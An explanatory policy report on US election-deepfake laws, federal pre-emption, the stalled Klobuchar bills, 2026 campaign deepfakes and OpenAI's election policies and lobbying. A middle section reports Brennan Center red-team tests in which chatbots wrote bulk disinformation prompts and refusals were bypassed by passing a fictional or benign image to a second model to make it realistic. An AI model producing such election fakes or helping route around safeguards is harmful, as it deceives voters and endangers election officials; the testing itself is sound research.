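A draft of the Maryland General Assembly's *Senate Bill 141* also covers more than candidates. It would forbid people to use deepfakes, knowingly or with reckless disregard, to misrepresent voting methods, election results or the official duties of election staff. A similar rule might cover the manipulated footage from Los Angeles.

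Many states restrict deepfakes only near an election. Lindenbaum and Broussard noted in 2024 that Texas's ban applied within 30 days of an election and California's label requirement within 60. Vermont's legislature passed a disclosure rule with a 90-day window in February 2026, according to BillTrack50. The Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to the use of synthetic media in elections* (2026) defines deceptive media of a candidate partly by whether it injures the candidate's reputation, so a flattering fake would need no label under that part of the definition. Courts elsewhere have objected to that kind of distinction between flattering and damaging fakes.

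Because of these differences, a party that wants to run one AI-made ad in several states has to check each state's definition, dates and label. In *What State AI Election Laws Mean For The 2026 Midterms*, Covington lawyer Shapanka saw no consensus emerging among the states and warned that campaigns, their vendors and AI developers also face older rules written for other problems.

Powers Gardner and Cleland have a more basic objection to most of these laws, arguing that a legislature cannot define AI well. A narrow definition lets a deceiver tell the same lie with a different tool, while a broad one may cover ordinary photo editing. They would rather punish specific kinds of deception, whatever the technology. Their criticism also applies to the deepfake bill and the FAIR Elections Act, since both depend on similar lists of AI techniques. The old rule on impersonating campaigns avoids this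 problem, but it currently covers too few people to replace a deepfake law.

### Would the federal ban displace the state laws?

Federal law sometimes displaces state law on the same subject, which lawyers call pre-emption. The deepfake bill has no pre-emption clause of its own, but it would amend the Federal Election Campaign Act, which has one. Under § 30143, the Act and the rules made under it override state law "with respect to election to Federal office". By placing the ban in that Act, Congress might take away some of the states' power over deepfakes without debating whether to do so.

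Read literally, the clause would displace every state deepfake law in federal races. Courts have usually read it more narrowly, because they presume Congress does not override state law lightly and because the Act is mainly about money. In 1993 a federal appeals court relied on the clause to block a Minnesota scheme to limit spending by congressional candidates. A year later, another appeals court applied state law to decide whether a Senate candidate owed his campaign's debts. The FEC's regulation on the subject similarly gives federal law control over the registration of political committees, financial reports and limits on contributions and spending, but leaves voter registration, voting fraud and the dates and places of elections to the states.

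Deepfake laws regulate what people say about candidates, which does not fit neatly into either campaign finance or the mechanics of voting. But the FEC has sometimes read the clause to cover political messages. In 2012, it advised a polling firm that federal law displaced New Hampshire's disclosure rule for certain phone surveys about federal candidates when federal campaigns or committees paid for them.

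States can currently argue that their deepfake laws apply to federal races because the Act barely addresses deepfakes. That argument would be much weaker if the deepfake bill passed, because the Act would then specify which fakes of federal candidates are illegal, which exceptions apply and who can sue. A defendant in a state case over such a fake could argue that Congress had settled the matter, and would probably win if the state law dealt specifically with election deepfakes.

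A state could reply that a person can comply with both laws by distributing no deepfakes, but § 30143 displaces some state laws even where there is no conflict. The state could also cite the deepfake bill's clause preserving other remedies. A candidate might persuade a court that a lawsuit under a state deepfake law is one of those remedies. A prosecutor would have more trouble, because a criminal charge is not a remedy for the candidate. Defamation claims would almost certainly survive because they do not depend on election law.

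The effect would vary from state to state. In Louisiana, the federal ban would be stricter than the state's labeling requirement, because a campaign could no longer run a convincing fake of a Senate candidate with a warning that failed to undo the deception. In Minnesota, the federal ban might weaken congressional candidates' current protection. The state can bring criminal charges over some deepfakes, while criminal penalties under the federal Act depend on how much money was involved. If the state law no longer applied, someone who posted a fake of a Senate candidate without spending money would face a lawsuit from the candidate or a civil case from the FEC, but probably no criminal charge.

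State laws would still govern races for governor and other state offices, because the Senate bill (U.S. Senate, 2025) covers only candidates for federal office. State bans on lying about polling places should also remain in force, even during a federal election, because the FEC's regulation leaves voting fraud to the states. If a court struck down the federal ban as unconstitutional, it could no longer override any state law.

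The AI Ads Act and the AI Transparency in Elections Act would raise the same pre-emption problem because they also amend the Federal Election Campaign Act, but the FAIR Elections Act would not, because its bans are not part of that law. OpenAI has taken positions on pre-emption in wider debates about AI regulation, but it did not mention the issue when it endorsed the deepfake bill. Congress could settle the issue by stating in one sentence whether states may keep enforcing their own deepfake laws in federal races.

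## How the two bills have fared in Congress since 2023

A Senate committee approved both bills in 2024, but a single senator then blocked the deepfake bill on the Senate floor. The sponsors reintroduced both bills in 2025, and the committee does not appear to have taken up either one since.

### The committee votes and OpenAI's first endorsement

Amy Klobuchar introduced the deepfake bill in September 2023 and the administrators bill in March 2024. As chair of the Senate Rules Committee at the time, she could put her own bills on its agenda. On 15 May 2024, the committee voted on both bills and on her bill requiring disclaimers on AI-made political ads. Axios reported that hours earlier, a bipartisan working group led by then-Majority Leader Chuck Schumer had called election bills a top priority for AI legislation.

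The committee approved the administrators bill 11–0 and the deepfake bill 9–2, according to Democracy Docket's *Senate Committee Advances Bills Ensuring AI Does Not Impact Security*. The Tech Oversight Project (2024), a group that campaigns against large technology companies, gave the same results in a statement that day. The 9–2 count excludes two absent senators who voted against the deepfake bill by proxy: Mitch McConnell, then the Senate Republican leader, and Ted Cruz of Texas. McConnell voted for the administrators bill, also by proxy.

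OpenAI had endorsed the deepfake bill the day before the meeting. Axios described this as the first time the company had backed election-related legislation. Liz Bourgeois, a spokesperson, said OpenAI did not want its own or anyone else's AI "to be used to deceive voters". The announcement did not cover the administrators bill, which the committee was also about to vote on.

When OpenAI backed the ban in May 2026, it was repeating a position it had taken two years earlier, though its election plan did not mention this. Its support for the administrators bill was probably new. That would fit its stated reason for wanting the guidelines, which was that AI models' cyber capabilities were growing. Those capabilities were a much smaller concern in 2024.

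### One objection on the Senate floor

Committee approval made the bills eligible for a vote of the full Senate but did not guarantee one. The majority leader decides which bills reach the floor, and a contested bill can take up days of floor time because opponents can prolong debate until 60 senators vote to end it. Democrats and their allies held only 51 seats. Schumer supported the deepfake bill but did not schedule a vote.

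On 31 July 2024, Klobuchar tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a faster route, but Deb Fischer blocked it on free-speech grounds. Klobuchar then made the same request for the disclaimer bill, and Fischer objected again. Klobuchar did not request consent for the administrators bill in that exchange, although nobody had opposed it at the May committee meeting, which Fischer attended.

The deepfake bill had prominent supporters. Besides OpenAI, Klobuchar named Microsoft, IBM and Salesforce, according to the Congressional Record. She also cited more than 40 national security experts and current and former officials, including two former defense secretaries, the Republican Chuck Hagel and the Democrat Leon Panetta. Trevor Potter, a Republican former chairman of the FEC, had also endorsed it.

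The companies' support probably had less influence than their prominence suggests. The bill would have given them no new duties as makers of AI, so they had little to lose by backing it. Their support also didn't answer Fischer's First Amendment objection. Four large technology companies could have reassured her about a burden on their industry, but they had no special authority on the First Amendment.

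Klobuchar hoped the Senate would return to the subject in the fall, but it passed neither bill. Both lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025, along with the committee's approval and a House version of the ban led by the Democrat Derek Kilmer and the Republican Tony Gonzales.

### A new chair and no further votes

Republicans won the Senate in November 2024, and McConnell became chair of the Rules Committee. *Padilla Leads Charge on Stopping Trump’s Attempts to “Take Over” Federal Elections*, from Senator Padilla's office, shows that McConnell was still chair in 2026. The change mattered for the deepfake bill because McConnell had voted against it and had opposed campaign finance regulation for decades. He had gone to the Supreme Court to challenge the 2002 law that created the term "federal election activity", which the deepfake bill borrows.

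Klobuchar reintroduced the ban on 31 March 2025 with four co-sponsors, Republicans Josh Hawley and Susan Collins and Democrats Chris Coons of Delaware and Michael Bennet of Colorado. The earlier version had five by the time of its committee vote. When Klobuchar publicized the bill that April, she told Axios that "voters deserve transparency". OpenAI may have taken the word "transparency", an odd one for a ban, from her. Klobuchar, Collins and Mark Kelly followed with the administrators bill in July.

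Julie Johnson, a Texas Democrat, introduced H.R. 5272 in the House as a companion to the deepfake bill. A companion is a matching bill that lets both chambers work on a proposal at once, but neither did. The law firm Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) listed both versions as "Introduced" on 3 August, as it had in May. There is no sign that either of the bills OpenAI endorsed received a hearing or vote between then and early December.

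The deepfake bill also had little support on the Rules Committee, where it most needed it. In June 2026, Legisletter's *S. 1213*, a page that tracks the bill, listed only one of the committee's 17 members, a Democrat, among those who had signed on. Hawley and Collins did not sit on the committee, so they could not press for a vote from inside it.

McConnell opposed the other bill but had supported the administrators bill in 2024, and it stalled too, probably because nobody who controlled the agenda treated it as urgent. Few people oppose a bill that calls for voluntary guidelines, but few senators will spend much effort on it. The bill also became less urgent after the EAC lost all its commissioners in July 2026, because the agency might have been unable to approve the guidelines.

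### Other deepfake bills moved further

Congress has legislated on deepfakes outside elections. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which became law in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish sexually exploitative images of people without their consent and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of receiving notice. Its Senate sponsor, Ted Cruz, had voted against the election ban a year earlier.

The DEFIANCE Act would let victims of sexually explicit deepfakes sue the people responsible. The Senate passed it on 13 January 2026 by unanimous consent, the procedure that had failed for the election ban. No senator wanted to defend such images, and a ban on them restricts very little political speech. The House had still not passed the bill by August.

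The NO FAKES Act is a closer comparison because it also raises hard questions about speech. It would give everyone a property right in their voice and likeness and require platforms to remove unauthorized AI replicas. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it by voice vote on 18 June 2026, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026). Several senators, including Cruz and Mike Lee, a Utah Republican, raised concerns about free speech or other parts of the text but let the bill advance while its sponsors worked on it.

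NO FAKES had advantages that the election ban lacked. It had 15 co-sponsors, eight of them Republicans. YouTube and TikTok supported it, and more than 16,000 people signed an open letter in its favor from SAG-AFTRA, the union for actors and broadcasters. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, was also negotiating with the White House to include it in a larger AI package. No comparable industry depends on stopping deepfakes of candidates, and politicians who might benefit from the election ban must also consider how it would restrict their own campaigns.

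OpenAI has supported both the DEFIANCE Act and the NO FAKES Act, so its backing does not explain why some deepfake bills advanced and others did not. The choice of committee probably mattered more. The Judiciary Committee took up NO FAKES despite its members' doubts, while the chair of the Rules Committee had already voted against the election ban.

If NO FAKES became law, it might achieve some of what the deepfake bill is meant to do. Ruth Alvarez, the hypothetical Senate candidate whose voice a blogger cloned, could send the platform a formal demand to take the recording down. The deepfake bill would give her no such procedure. Under NO FAKES, a platform that made no good-faith effort to remove such material could face penalties of up to $750,000 per work. But the bill has exemptions for parody, news and documentaries, and a court would have to decide how far they protect campaign material.

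### Whether either endorsement changed a vote

There is no evidence that OpenAI's 2024 endorsement changed a vote. It came one day before the committee meeting, when most members had probably made up their minds. The sponsor chaired the committee and her party had a majority on it, so she did not need to win over any opponents. Fischer, McConnell and Cruz opposed the bill anyway. OpenAI's support also did not prevent Fischer's objection two and a half months later.

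There was no vote for the 2026 endorsement to influence, but it could have attracted co-sponsors. In March 2026, BillTrack50 listed five sponsors for the deepfake bill, Klobuchar and four colleagues. Legisletter listed the same four co-sponsors in June, after the endorsement. A few weeks is little time to win over senators, especially in an election year, but the bill did not advance over the summer either.

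An endorsement may have effects that a co-sponsor list does not show, such as discouraging other AI companies from lobbying against a bill or getting the endorser into meetings about its wording. Axios pointed out in 2024 that such endorsements earned OpenAI goodwill among lawmakers and a place in discussions about how bills would work. Those benefits go mainly to OpenAI, which could enjoy them even if the bill did not pass.

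### What happens after 3 January 2027

Both bills will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless they become law first, which is very unlikely. In the few weeks left, the Senate could still pass them by unanimous consent or attach them to a larger bill, but the House would also have to agree. If they lapse, supporters will have to introduce new bills.

They will have to do so without Klobuchar, who won Minnesota's election for governor on 3 November and takes office on 4 January, according to MPR News' *Amy Klobuchar is Minnesota’s next governor. What happens to her Senate seat?* (2026). Even if she resigns at the last moment, she will have only about a day in the new Congress. CBS News' *Governor-elect Amy Klobuchar indicates she'll appoint her temporary U.S. Senate successor* reports that she has indicated she will choose her temporary successor. The successor could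 take up her bills, but will also have to prepare almost immediately for a special election in November 2027.

Collins is also leaving, having lost her Maine seat to the Democrat Troy Jackson (Stanton, 2026, *Troy Jackson beats Susan Collins, ousting Maine GOP veteran*). She was the only Republican who helped introduce the administrators bill, so its supporters will need another Republican if they want to keep it bipartisan. Kelly could reintroduce it. The deepfake bill is in a better position because Hawley's and Bennet's terms run until at least January 2029, and either could lead it.

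Nobody appears to have publicly promised to reintroduce either bill. That is not unusual in December, when newly elected members have not yet taken their seats and parties are still assigning committees. Both bills will soon expire, and if OpenAI wants its support to carry over, it will have to say whether it backs any replacements, whose wording may differ.

The election also improved the bills' chances in one respect, since Democrats will control both chambers. The Senate Democratic Caucus' *Leader Schumer Announces Historic Senate Democratic Leadership Team For The 120th Congress* (2026) put their Senate majority at 56 seats. Schumer, who argued for the election bills in 2024, remains the party's Senate leader. If every Democrat supported the ban and Hawley joined them, Schumer would need three more Republicans to reach 60 votes and end debate, compared with eight in 2024. Fischer can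 still block unanimous consent, but 60 senators could bring the bill to a vote over her objection.

Alex Padilla of California will probably chair the Rules Committee. He is its top-ranking Democrat, according to his office's *Committee Assignments*, and the party that wins control usually promotes the person in that position. Seniority has historically mattered most in choosing chairs, Jenner & Block's *Democrats Flip the Senate* noted, although party rules and internal votes also matter. The choice was not yet official in early December. K&L Gates' *Congressional Oversight Following the Midterm Elections* (2026) expected members to settle many committee posts informally before the new Congress formalizes them in January.

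Padilla would be friendlier to AI election laws than McConnell, but he might not begin with the ban that OpenAI endorsed, which he has not co-sponsored. He did help introduce the FAIR Elections Act, the bill against AI-made lies about voting. In the June debate on NO FAKES, he wanted more work on that bill's duties for platforms and other companies. He could combine the FAIR Elections Act with the deepfake ban, but would then have to defend the ban's broader limits on political speech.

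The new Democratic leadership team includes sponsors of several competing proposals. Brian Schatz, who will round up the party's votes as the next whip, leads the AI Labeling Act with Mark Warner, a vice chair of the caucus. Padilla will be chief deputy whip. Adam Schiff, who sponsors the AI Ads Act, will help run the party's communications. The team does not include Coons or Bennet, the deepfake bill's Democratic co-sponsors.

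Joe Morelle, the top Democrat on the House committee that handles election bills, has been promoting labels on AI-made political ads, so a labelling law may get a vote before a ban does. Either would need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override a veto. Senate Democrats hold 56 seats, eleven short of two-thirds.

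## Election deepfakes in the 2026 campaign and how many the ban would reach

Congress did not pass the deepfake bill in time for the 2026 campaign, which produced many deepfakes. The bill would probably cover two of the six cases below, both videos that Republicans made of Democratic senators. It might cover a third, a Russia-linked fake about a Senate nominee. It would not cover an ad in the California governor's race, a mayoral candidate's fake of himself or doctored footage of a ballot count. These cases are prominent rather than representative, so they are weak evidence of what share of all election deepfakes the ban would reach.

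### Fakes aimed at Senate candidates

During the October 2025 government shutdown, the National Republican Senatorial Committee, the party's campaign arm for Senate races, posted a video on social media in which an AI-made Chuck Schumer repeats the phrase "every day gets better for us". Schumer had said those words to a reporter from the news site Punchbowl News while explaining his party's shutdown strategy, but not in the scene the video showed. A small mark on the video disclosed that it was AI-made. The OECD's *AI Deepfakes Used to Mislead Voters in 2026 US Midterm Campaigns* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, named the committee as a notable user of videos that misrepresent candidates.

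The bill probably covers the video even though the quotation is real, because Schumer never delivered it on camera as shown. The committee would still have a respectable defense. It could argue that the mark gave viewers accurate information, and that showing a politician saying his own words is not "materially" deceptive. It could also point out that Schumer is not up for election until 2028, but he would still count as a candidate if he had already raised more than $5,000 for that race, as long-serving senators often have.

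A video from Georgia the following month is closer to what the sponsors had in mind. The Senate campaign of Mike Collins, a Republican congressman, posted a fake video of Jon Ossoff, the Democrat who held the seat and was running for re-election in 2026. In it, Ossoff appears to say that he has just voted to keep the government shut down, and that he wouldn't know whether this hurts farmers because he has only seen a farm on Instagram. Collins's campaign plainly wanted to influence the race. His best defense would be satire, since the line about Instagram sounds like a joke. But the line about the vote sounds like something a senator might say, so a court would have to decide whether one joke makes the whole clip a parody.

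On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video that was probably AI-made falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic nominee for Senate, of misconduct. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, the video was linked to Russia, and Google's and Microsoft's AI tools then repeated its falsehoods.

If the video contained a fake of Talarico himself, the ban would cover it. If it showed only an invented accuser and nobody paid to promote it, the ban might not, because it covers unpaid clips only if they are "of" a federal candidate. Talarico would have had two weeks to find a defendant, who was probably abroad, and persuade a judge. Either way, the bill would not cover the chatbots' written answers.

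### Fakes the ban would miss

The bill protects candidates for federal office, but much of the AI material in American politics is about other people. The Spokesman-Review's *AI-generated content is flooding political campaigns* (2026) described a July ad in which Gavin Newsom, California's governor, operates a robotic Democratic Party machine. The machine picks a grinning Xavier Becerra, a former health secretary, as the next governor, and Newsom says it exists "to make sure that nothing ever changes".

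The ban would not cover that ad because it concerned a state race. Even in a Senate race, the ad would probably be lawful, because few viewers would mistake a robot choosing governors for real footage. Neither point depends on who paid for the ad, how many people saw it or whether it had a label.

Andrew Cuomo's case is different because the deepfake of him came from his own campaign. Cuomo, a former Democratic governor of New York, ran for mayor of New York City as an independent in 2025, and his campaign released an AI video of him doing jobs he had never held, such as driving a subway train. Robinson wrote in *Cuomo Deepfaked Himself. You Can Too* that the campaign did not mean voters to think the video was real. Robinson also quoted Anika Collier Navaroli, a journalism professor at Columbia, who feared it was "normalizing something that's going to be really bad when used in malicious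 ways". The bill would not apply because mayor is not a federal office. If Cuomo had been running for Congress, his consent would not have exempted the video, and his lawyers would have had to argue that it was obviously fake.

The altered footage of ballot counting that Los Angeles County's registrar reported after California's June primary showed no candidate. The deepfake bill would ban sharing it only in a paid communication that supported or attacked a federal candidate. Some rival bills in Congress deal with lies about voting, but OpenAI did not endorse those.

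This gap could matter a lot, because many of the false claims in the campaign were about voting. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources and tracks false claims, had identified 32 false claims about the midterms by 26 October, 14 of which alleged election fraud, according to EconoTimes' *Brennan Center Finds Only One Company Improved Election Safeguards* (2026). NewsGuard found the claims in 432 places across 12 platforms, with 57% of the appearances on the social network X. The list mixes AI fakes with ordinary rumors, so it doesn't measure how many deepfakes circulated. It does suggest that a law about candidates' faces and voices would miss a large share of the false claims, even if every one came as an AI video.

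### What the Brennan Center's tests found

The Brennan Center tested how easily someone could make fakes about voting with popular AI tools, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and the image and video generator Runway. It ran the main study between February and August 2026 and repeated the image tests in October. In *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*, Hendrix (2026) interviewed Lawrence Norden, one of the study's seven authors, about how the study worked.

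The researchers began with text, posing as people who sympathized with election conspiracy theories. They presented six chatbots with common falsehoods, such as the claim that voting machines are rigged, and pressed any chatbot that disagreed. All six rejected every theory, but half of the responses contained an inaccuracy or a bad citation. Claude, for instance, correctly explained why bribing one election worker would not rig an election, but added that officials count ballots only when party observers are present. Ahmed noted that no state requires this. Some citations were broken links to government pages that the Trump administration had taken down.

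The chatbots were much less careful when the researchers asked for help with deception, and all of them gave advice on making fake content convincing. The researchers then tested whether a person could produce such fakes in bulk by asking for a hundred ready-made prompts to paste into an image generator. Most of the chatbots refused. Grok wrote the prompts, though it warned that some of the images might cause unrest, and explained that "election disinformation isn't listed in disallowed activities".

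The researchers used the prompts to get every generator to produce false content. The results included a picture of someone pushing a pile of mail ballots into a drop box, a forged federal memo about millions of supposedly ineligible voters, and an invented raid on people registering voters. Norden told Hendrix that each tool made "at least a decent number" of deceptive items, many of them very convincing. The tools sometimes added unrequested details that made the items more persuasive, such as government seals or real officials.

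The Brennan Center described its results rather than reporting a success rate, so they are hard to compare with earlier tests. In March 2024, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (2024), an advocacy group, reported that four image tools, including the paid version of ChatGPT, had produced election disinformation in 41% of its tests and in 59% of those about voting specifically. The Brennan Center's results do not show whether the 2026 tools complied more often, but they do show that the false text in images, which often gave away older fakes through errors such as misspelled letterheads, had become much more convincing.

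*The Second AI Election* (Norden and Harris, 2026) emphasizes how easily people could bypass some of the safeguards. When the researchers asked Runway for a picture of someone tampering with mail ballots, it drew the scene with ordinary letters instead. They then gave the picture to Gemini and asked it to replace the letters with ballots, and it did.

The researchers also showed the fakes to the chatbots and asked whether they were authentic. Norden called the chatbots "uniformly bad" at this. Some credited AI images to real photographers or matched them with news events, which could make a doubtful viewer more confident in a fake. California's AI Transparency Act, which took effect on 2 August, requires companies to put digital labels in the images their tools generate, but Ahmed (2026), in *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law*, found that most chatbots did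 not check for the labels. Norden said Gemini was the exception. It read the metadata, did better than before, and told users when the evidence was inconclusive. The law does not require companies to use labels that their competitors' tools can read, so a chatbot may still miss a fake made with another company's tool.

Ahmed and Doyle (2026), in *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever to Create Fake Election*, retested six image generators and found that by October, less than a month before the vote, only one company had made real improvements in safety. Gemini's pictures had become more realistic and lost their visible watermark, though an invisible one remained. Meta AI produced a fake executive order restricting mail voting, which it had refused to make in April, although some of the text was garbled.

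The deepfake bill places no express duty on the maker of an image tool, so none of this would have put an AI company in breach of it. The ban usually would not have stopped people from posting the examples above either, because none of them shows a candidate.

### How ChatGPT did

OpenAI was the company that improved. In the first round of tests, ChatGPT occasionally produced realistic fakes, and its safeguards varied by version. The researchers asked the slower version, which reasons before it answers, for a Department of Homeland Security memo about a cover-up of election fraud. It declined, but offered to make a version marked as fictional, from a "Department of Hypothetical Security". The researchers accepted, then gave the result to the faster version and asked it to remove the mark and restore the real department's name, which it did in about a second.

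OpenAI had fixed that problem by October. The faster version of ChatGPT drew the memo as a cartoon, and the slower one refused the request. ChatGPT also answered the other prompts about election fraud with cartoons, so consistently that Ahmed cited it as an example for the rest of the industry.

NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d’images d’OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* (2026), published in late October, reported that OpenAI's new image generator produced images of false claims about midterm candidates 80% of the time. This is compatible with the Brennan Center's much more favorable finding, because the Brennan Center asked mainly about voting and fraud, while NewsGuard asked about candidates. OpenAI seems to have fixed the problem with images about voting and fraud, but not the problem with images about candidates.

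OpenAI used to be stricter about images of candidates. It said it rejected more than 250,000 requests for images of people on the two main presidential tickets in the month before the 2024 election. In March 2025 it relaxed its rules on pictures of public figures. That October, its video generator Sora 2 made realistic videos of false claims in 16 of 20 attempts (Rubinson and Chomnalez, 2025, *OpenAI's Sora*), though not all of those claims concerned elections. Google's competing image generator, Nano Banana Pro, did no better. It illustrated all 30 false claims NewsGuard gave it on the first attempt, including one about people rifling through a ballot drop box in Arizona.

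### OpenAI's own election rules

The cartoons reflect a policy in the October update to OpenAI's election plan, which said the company now applied "image stylization" to requests for images that depict election interference or might discourage people from voting. Someone who asks for a photograph of endless lines outside a polling station gets an illustration instead. People can still use the illustration to comment on long lines, but it is harder to pass off as news. OpenAI's ban on election interference also applies to the cartoons.

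The image rule and the bill OpenAI endorsed therefore overlap very little. The bill covers fakes of candidates, which OpenAI's generator was still making in NewsGuard's test, but not most of the scenes of fraud and obstruction that the rule covers. OpenAI could extend its rule to realistic fakes of candidates without waiting for Congress, although one could call it sensible for the company to handle one danger and the law the other.

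OpenAI's ban on "scaled campaign messaging" applies to candidates. Customers may not use its products to mass-produce images, videos or text for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure, though campaigns may use them for work such as translation, planning and internal briefings. The rule is much broader than the deepfake bill in that it forbids truthful messages as well as deceptive ones, but narrower in that it covers only "scaled" messaging. OpenAI does not say how much output counts as "scaled", and a single video like the one of Ossoff might not qualify, though it could break the company's separate rule against deceiving people about where content came from. A customer who breaks the rules can lose access to OpenAI's products but does not have to compensate the candidate.

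In the last week of October, OpenAI also opened an Election Operations Center, which the press called a war room. According to WPXI's *Election 2026* (2026), it was to stay active until officials had counted all the votes. Josh Lawson, the company's head of civic and strategic risk, said the center brought OpenAI's teams together to respond quickly to new problems and enforce its policies. Parks (2026) described two concerns in *OpenAI starts election ‘war room’ to monitor products during midterm races*. One was that people would use the models against OpenAI's terms, and the other was that the models themselves would go rogue.

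A center like this can act within hours, much faster than a court or the FEC. But it can do little about deepfakes made with another company's model, and some of the abuse OpenAI catches doesn't involve deepfakes. Earlier in October, OpenAI reported that it had stopped Iranian operatives who used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and place almost 100 fabricated stories in news outlets around the world.

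A company can also drop measures like these whenever it wants. Before the 2024 election, OpenAI and other technology companies signed an accord in Munich, promising to act against deceptive AI content in elections. Norden told Hendrix in August 2026 that the accord's website seemed to have disappeared and that he had seen no recent reports on whether the companies were keeping their promises. Companies would find it harder to quietly abandon a legal requirement, which is a good reason to want a federal law, though not necessarily this ban.

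### Whether deepfakes change votes

*Don't Panic Yet*, a paper from the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that the evidence does not justify the widespread alarm about deepfakes swaying elections. It cites a survey in eight countries that found 84% of people were concerned about the use of AI to create fake content.

The 2024 election supports the sceptics. *Not the AI election*, by the fact-checking site PolitiFact, concluded that AI had not driven two of the biggest falsehoods of the campaign's last weeks, the invented story about immigrants eating pets and the lies about the federal response to hurricanes. Politicians and their supporters spread those through speeches and ordinary posts. The magician who made the audio for the fake Biden robocall in New Hampshire said it took 20 minutes and cost a dollar, yet the call stood out partly because nobody repeated it. If deepfakes were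 both cheap and effective, campaigns should have used far more of them.

Simple edits can mislead voters too. In 2019, someone slowed down a video of Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, so that her speech sounded slurred, and millions of people watched it. The edit did not require machine learning, so the deepfake bill would not ban a video like it. Norden said that the conspiracy theories that catch on repeat what people have heard in earlier elections. An AI picture of a stuffed ballot box may therefore mostly reach people who already believe that this kind of fraud happens.

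Experiments have found that political deepfakes have modest effects. In a study published in 2020, Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick showed about 2,000 people in Britain a deepfake of Barack Obama. Viewers who saw it without an explanation were no more likely to be fooled than those who saw the full video, which revealed the trick, but they were more likely to be unsure whether it was real. That uncertainty was associated with lower trust in news on social media. A small Dutch experiment by Tom Dobber and colleagues, published in 2021, found that a deepfake lowered people's opinion of the politician it showed but not of his party. In the United States, Soubhik Barari and colleagues found that a fake video of a political scandal was about as convincing as the same story told in text or audio.

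These studies used cruder fakes than those possible in 2026, and they measured opinions soon after people watched one clip. They cannot show how a voter would react to a convincing recording that friends had shared and a chatbot had confirmed. This could have happened with the Talarico video, because an AI tool might have repeated the accusation to people who tried to check it. The 2024 experience is also a weak guide to later elections because realistic video is now so easy to make.

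The 2026 evidence does not settle the argument. NewsGuard counted where false claims appeared, and the Brennan Center measured what AI tools would produce, but neither measured how many voters saw a fake or changed their minds because of one. To measure a particular clip's effect, researchers would have to compare similar voters who did and did not see it, and the platforms hold most of the data they would need. Surveys could also miss an effect large enough to decide a close race.

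The sceptics are probably right that deepfakes have not swung a national election in the United States. That weakens the case for the ban as a way to protect election results, and a court applying strict scrutiny would take it into account. It is a weaker objection to letting candidates sue over fakes of themselves, because a false recording can harm candidates even if it doesn't make them lose.

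Some of the most serious harm falls on people the bill would not protect. In the Brennan Center's regular polls, around 30% of local election officials say they have experienced threats, harassment or abuse because of their jobs. Norden attributed the growing threats to false claims about elections, including some that people now support with AI. A county clerk who appears in a fake video of ballot fraud may need security at the office and at home, but could not sue under the deepfake bill.

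## Which AI laws OpenAI has backed and opposed

Since 2024, OpenAI has taken a public position on more than a dozen AI bills in Congress and the states, including the two election bills. It has readily backed laws that restrict people who misuse AI. Its position on laws that bind AI developers has shifted from opposing the toughest one in 2024, to lobbying to shape milder ones in 2025, to asking Congress for mandatory safety rules by September 2026.

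### Laws for people who misuse AI

OpenAI has supported the NO FAKES Act, the bill against unauthorized AI replicas of people, since 2024. The act would require more of technology companies than the deepfake bill would. Under the 2025 Senate version, a platform that took down a replica after a proper notice would also have to use a digital fingerprint of the file to catch matching copies.

The bill also has a narrow clause that would make a company liable for offering a product designed mainly to produce unauthorized replicas of particular people, or one marketed for that purpose. The clause would clearly cover an app that its maker advertised as a way to clone a certain singer's voice. It would almost certainly not cover ChatGPT, even if ChatGPT sometimes produced an unauthorized replica, because people use it mostly for other things.

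OpenAI would still have takedown duties on any platform it ran. It launched its video generator Sora in 2025 as an app with a public feed of users' clips, and actors who found an unauthorized digital replica of themselves in such a feed could send the company a notice. NO FAKES would therefore place some burden on OpenAI, though probably much less than on a large video platform such as YouTube.

The DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims of sexually explicit deepfakes sue, would require less of OpenAI. The lawsuits would mainly target individuals who make or share the images, and the bill would not regulate how OpenAI builds or tests its models. OpenAI endorsed the bill in June 2026, five months after the Senate passed it. According to MLex's *OpenAI endorses US Defiance Act targeting nonconsensual deepfakes* (2026), Senators Dick Durbin and Lindsey Graham announced that OpenAI was the first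 AI company to endorse it. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, called the bill "smart legislation".

By May 2026 OpenAI had also endorsed the Kids Online Safety Act, a federal bill that would place new requirements on social media platforms. The two election bills are similar in that neither places duties specifically on AI developers.

### Two California bills in 2024

California's SB 1047 was the first major American bill to regulate frontier models, the most advanced AI systems. It would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, and, from 2026, hire an outside auditor every year. The state attorney general could have sued a developer whose model caused a catastrophe.

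OpenAI opposed California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, in an August 2024 letter to its sponsor, state senator Scott Wiener. The company argued that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers and businesses out of California, and that the federal government should set the rules on AI safety risks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill the next month. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI safety group Encode AI, later said that Newsom did so partly at the urging of OpenAI's lobbyists. Newsom's office denies that any one company engineers the governor's decisions. Calvin is a longtime opponent of OpenAI, which subpoenaed him in 2025 over his work on another California bill.

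While opposing SB 1047, OpenAI supported another California bill, AB 3211. That bill would have required AI companies to embed provenance data in the images, audio and video their systems made, and large platforms to show that data to users. OpenAI said such measures were especially important in an election year. The Assembly passed the bill without opposition, but the session ended before the full Senate voted on it.

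AB 3211 would have bound OpenAI directly, but the company was already attaching metadata to its images, so it had a head start on compliance. In 2024, OpenAI was willing to accept a legal duty to mark what its models produced, but not a state law, enforceable by lawsuit, on how it developed them.

### Reverse federalism

A week before OpenAI published its election plan, Lehane explained a broader strategy, which he calls "reverse federalism", in Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy*. OpenAI wanted a national law on AI safety, but Congress was deadlocked, so the company would ask several large states to pass matching laws. A developer selling nationwide would then face roughly the same rules everywhere, and Congress could later copy them into federal law.

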